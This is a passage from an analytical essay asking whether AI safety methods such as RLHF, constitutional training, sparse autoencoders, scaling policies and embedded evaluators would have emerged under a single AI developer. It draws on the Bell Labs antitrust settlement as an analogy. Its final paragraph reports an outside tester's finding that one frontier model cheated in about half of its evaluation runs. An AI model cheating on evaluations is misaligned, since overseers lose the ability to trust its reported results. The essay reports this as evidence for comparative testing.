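Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about the race between companies. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano found the $10 billion figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. By that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was willing to accept the estimate.

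They still disagreed about how much the new money sped up AI development. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, very powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building such AI, and because ChatGPT might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He worried even more that new companies would enter and make regulation harder. Another commenter suggested that large companies might welcome regulation, since they can bear costs that would cripple smaller competitors.

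All these numbers are guesses, and even Habryka's comes to less than four months. The argument still matters here because a single developer would have had no rivals to race. If RLHF did help start a race, then rivalry both spread a safety method and increased the danger through the same product.

According to a further comment, Christiano's work on RLHF had either achieved nothing, because others would have developed it anyway, or done harm by making AI more useful. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to do something sooner and in a different way. In an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called his contribution to RLHF "mostly a case of acceleration", whereas he thought his newer research, on mathematical explanations of why neural networks behave as they do, was strange enough that it might never happen without his team. The number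 of independent searchers matters most for strange ideas like these.

A single developer would almost certainly have found RLHF, but it would probably have been slower to use it in products. A monopolist with a profitable search engine would have had little reason to hurry. Google, though much larger than OpenAI, published no evidence of using RLHF in a released model until a year after OpenAI had shown how much customers liked models trained with it.

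### Constitutional training

DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI arrived at parts of this method within about six months. Their teams had a common background in OpenAI's work on human feedback, so they were not fully independent. But they were solving the same problem separately, as one would expect if the idea was easy to find.

A sole developer would also have wanted AI judges to save money. AI judgements are far cheaper than human ones, and a company that served every user in the world would have needed a great many of them. It would probably have started using AI judges within a year of when developers actually did.

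A company needs written standards to train its judge, but it doesn't have to publish them. Anthropic and OpenAI both published theirs, though no law required it. People might have pressed a monopolist harder to reveal what it was teaching its chatbot, because they could not have switched to another, but they would have had no other company's standards to compare. Because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote different kinds of standard, anyone can now study how models trained on each behave. A sole developer would have had to choose one approach for everybody, or train models on both and publish the comparison.

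### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders come closest to a clear case of multiple discovery. However, the outside group that published just before Anthropic built on an explanation from Chris Olah's team at Anthropic. Olah had begun the research programme at OpenAI, and he might have produced that explanation there if OpenAI had been the only developer.

A developer has much less reason to pay for this method than for AI judges, because it does nothing visible for customers and is expensive to apply to a large model. Outsiders could have shown that it worked on small models, but only a developer could have tried it on Claude or GPT-4. OpenAI funded Olah's early work, which is some evidence that a sole developer would have kept paying. But OpenAI released its large study only after Anthropic's, and it seems to have relied on the method less since.

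Rivals may have contributed here mainly by casting doubt on sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind published its negative result and turned to simple probes, while Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders. A company with a single head of research would have been more likely to back only one of these approaches, and it could have chosen the wrong one. Academics reached similar negative results without DeepMind, so a sole developer would still have heard the criticism, though perhaps from people it could more easily ignore.

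### Scaling policies

The nonprofit METR proposed these policies, so their discovery did not depend on competition between developers. Shared employment matters here too, because METR began inside a nonprofit that Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, a few weeks after Anthropic published the first policy, Christiano said he had been pushing labs to adopt such policies. He said the labs that thought a catastrophe was plausible within about five years were more interested, but that there were few of them.

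This is a good argument for having more than one developer. A nonprofit with a new idea can start with the most willing company, then show the others that a leading developer has agreed to it. If there had been only one company to persuade, METR would have depended on one set of managers.

Christiano thought that published scaling policies would also let people state exactly which precautions one developer took and another did not, instead of having only a vague sense of who was careful. A single developer with no rivals would not have this reason to publish one. Governments might have asked for a policy anyway, as Britain did in 2023, and large companies usually answer such requests, though their answers are often vaguer.

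A sole developer would have been better at keeping the promise, and would not have needed a competitor clause. When the interviewer asked how much better things would be with only one group building AI, Christiano replied that competition makes it hard to switch off AI systems after something goes wrong, and gives people a reason to deploy systems they don't understand. He thought most of the harm ultimately comes from many people being able to develop AI. A monopolist that pauses loses time and some revenue, but it doesn't lose its lead to a rival.

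So a single developer would have been less likely to make the promise or to have an excuse for abandoning it. It probably would not have published a detailed policy until a law required one.

### Embedded evaluators

A developer could have found this idea without a rival, because supervisors already worked inside banks and Apollo Research was preparing for such a role before Dario Amodei made his pledge. But its use did depend on a rival's example, since Sam Altman made OpenAI's promise in direct reply to Amodei.

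A sole developer would have had one less reason to refuse outside scrutiny. It could hardly defend redactions, as Anthropic does, by arguing that the details would help other developers, although it might still fear foreign governments and thieves. But it would also have had little to gain from letting evaluators in, because recruits and customers who wanted more openness would have had no competitor to turn to.

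The most likely way for evaluators to get inside a monopoly is by law, as supervisors got inside banks. Governments tend to regulate monopolies more closely than competitive industries, so such a law might have come sooner than it will for today's developers. It might also have come only after a disaster.

### The verdicts

The percentages below are rough judgements, and other readers of the same evidence could reasonably move them by 20 points.

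| Method | Chance that somebody finds it by December 2026 | Most likely result with a single developer | Confidence in that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for language models | 99% | Found, and used in products a year or more later | 65% |
| AI judge applying written standards | 97% | Found and used within a year of the actual date | 85% |
| Publicly available principles | 95% | Found, but the company keeps the text private | 50% |
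| Sparse autoencoders | 95% | Found, but tested less on large models | 55% |
| Scaling policies | 95% | Found, but no detailed public promise until a law requires one | 60% |
| Embedded evaluators | 95% | Found, but not used without a law | 75% |

With a single developer, each of the six methods would probably still have been discovered. But that developer would probably have used them less, especially the ones that let outsiders judge the company.

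The table is unavoidably biased because it contains only methods that somebody found. It omits methods that all the rivals missed, including those a patient monopolist would have found by spending five years on a project with no product at the end. The comparison therefore can't show that rivals discover more in total than a monopolist would.

### One group that split

The verdicts assume that the sole developer employs the staff of all the rival developers. This assumption matters a lot because much of the apparent variety comes from one group of people. Anthropic's founders, Christiano and several of the researchers who later worked for rivals had all been at OpenAI. If they had stayed together, they would have had the same training and many of the same ideas.

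The split added another set of managers with a budget. If Anthropic's founders did leave mainly over safety, some of their projects might not have been funded at OpenAI. But if they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI more careful, and the public record isn't enough to determine which effect would have been larger.

Having several frontier developers lets safety researchers continue their work elsewhere if they disagree with their employer. When Jan Leike fell out with OpenAI over safety, he could take his research to a rival with similar computing power. Under a monopoly, he could have moved to a university but could not have trained a frontier model there. Employees who can leave also have more influence over managers who want to keep them.

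Universities and nonprofits would still have existed alongside a monopolist, and they produced much of this work, including DPO and the idea of scaling policies. But they depended on the companies for models to study and for adoption of their methods. The sparse autoencoder work published before Anthropic's used open-weight models, and DPO spread quickly because several developers wanted a cheaper alternative to RLHF. A monopolist that released no weights and published little would have left outsiders with less to work on and no other developer to adopt their results.

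### What happened when Bell Labs had to share

The Bell System, the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century, was able to invent without serious rivals in its main business. Researchers at Bell Labs, its research arm, are credited with the transistor, the solar cell and the laser. Because of Bell's wartime work and its commitment to basic science, 58% of the patents it held in 1956 had their main use outside telecommunications.

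The American government sued Bell for monopolising the telephone equipment market. Under a 1956 settlement, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every other industry. This opened 7,820 patents at once, or 1.3% of all those in force in the United States. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017; published 2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. The published version compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners.

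In the first five years, citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000, which implies roughly 5,900 without the settlement (1,000 ÷ 0.17). More than two-thirds of the increase came from young and small companies and individual inventors, who find it harder than large firms to negotiate licences. Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Patenting in the fields that the settlement opened grew by 25% compared with similar fields, and kept growing afterwards.

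Almost none of this happened in telecommunications, the industry the government had hoped to open up. Bell still owned the local telephone companies, which refused to connect any telephone not made in Bell's own factories, so free patents were of little use to rivals that had no way to reach customers.

People also left Bell to start companies. Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who credited the start of the commercial semiconductor industry to Bell's liberal licensing and to departing staff such as William Shockley, who founded a company in Palo Alto. Shockley's departure closely parallels those of OpenAI's former employees, although he went into a field that Bell could not enter.

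Bell's dominance seems to have held back other people's use of its inventions more than the inventions themselves. Encouragingly for AI safety, developers already publish many of their methods, so a sole developer that kept publishing would resemble Bell after 1956. The result for telecommunications is less encouraging, because an outsider could improve a sole developer's published filter, but only that developer could install the improvement in a frontier model, just as only Bell could decide which telephones to connect.

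The study is a limited guide. It counts patent citations, which don't show whether the new inventions were important. It compares Bell's open patents with other patents rather than a monopoly with a competitive industry, so it can't show which inventions Bell missed. Most of the new inventors worked in industries where Bell sold nothing, so their work is better evidence for open access than for competition between rivals.

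### Who would have checked the claims?

A company has less reason to look for faults in its own claims than in a competitor's. Google's researchers, rather than Anthropic's, isolated the effect of the AI judge, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. A single developer would have had to rely on universities, nonprofits and governments for outside checks, and they have usually had less computing power and less access to models.

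However, a company can't check a rival's internal security or unreleased models, and it may keep awkward findings about the rival to itself, as Google DeepMind has reportedly done.

Having several developers also lets outside testers compare models. Gray Swan's finding that Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs was damning because GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever cheated in the same scenarios. If Grok had been the only frontier model, its developer could have replied that capable agents simply cheat that often, and nobody could have pointed to a counterexample.
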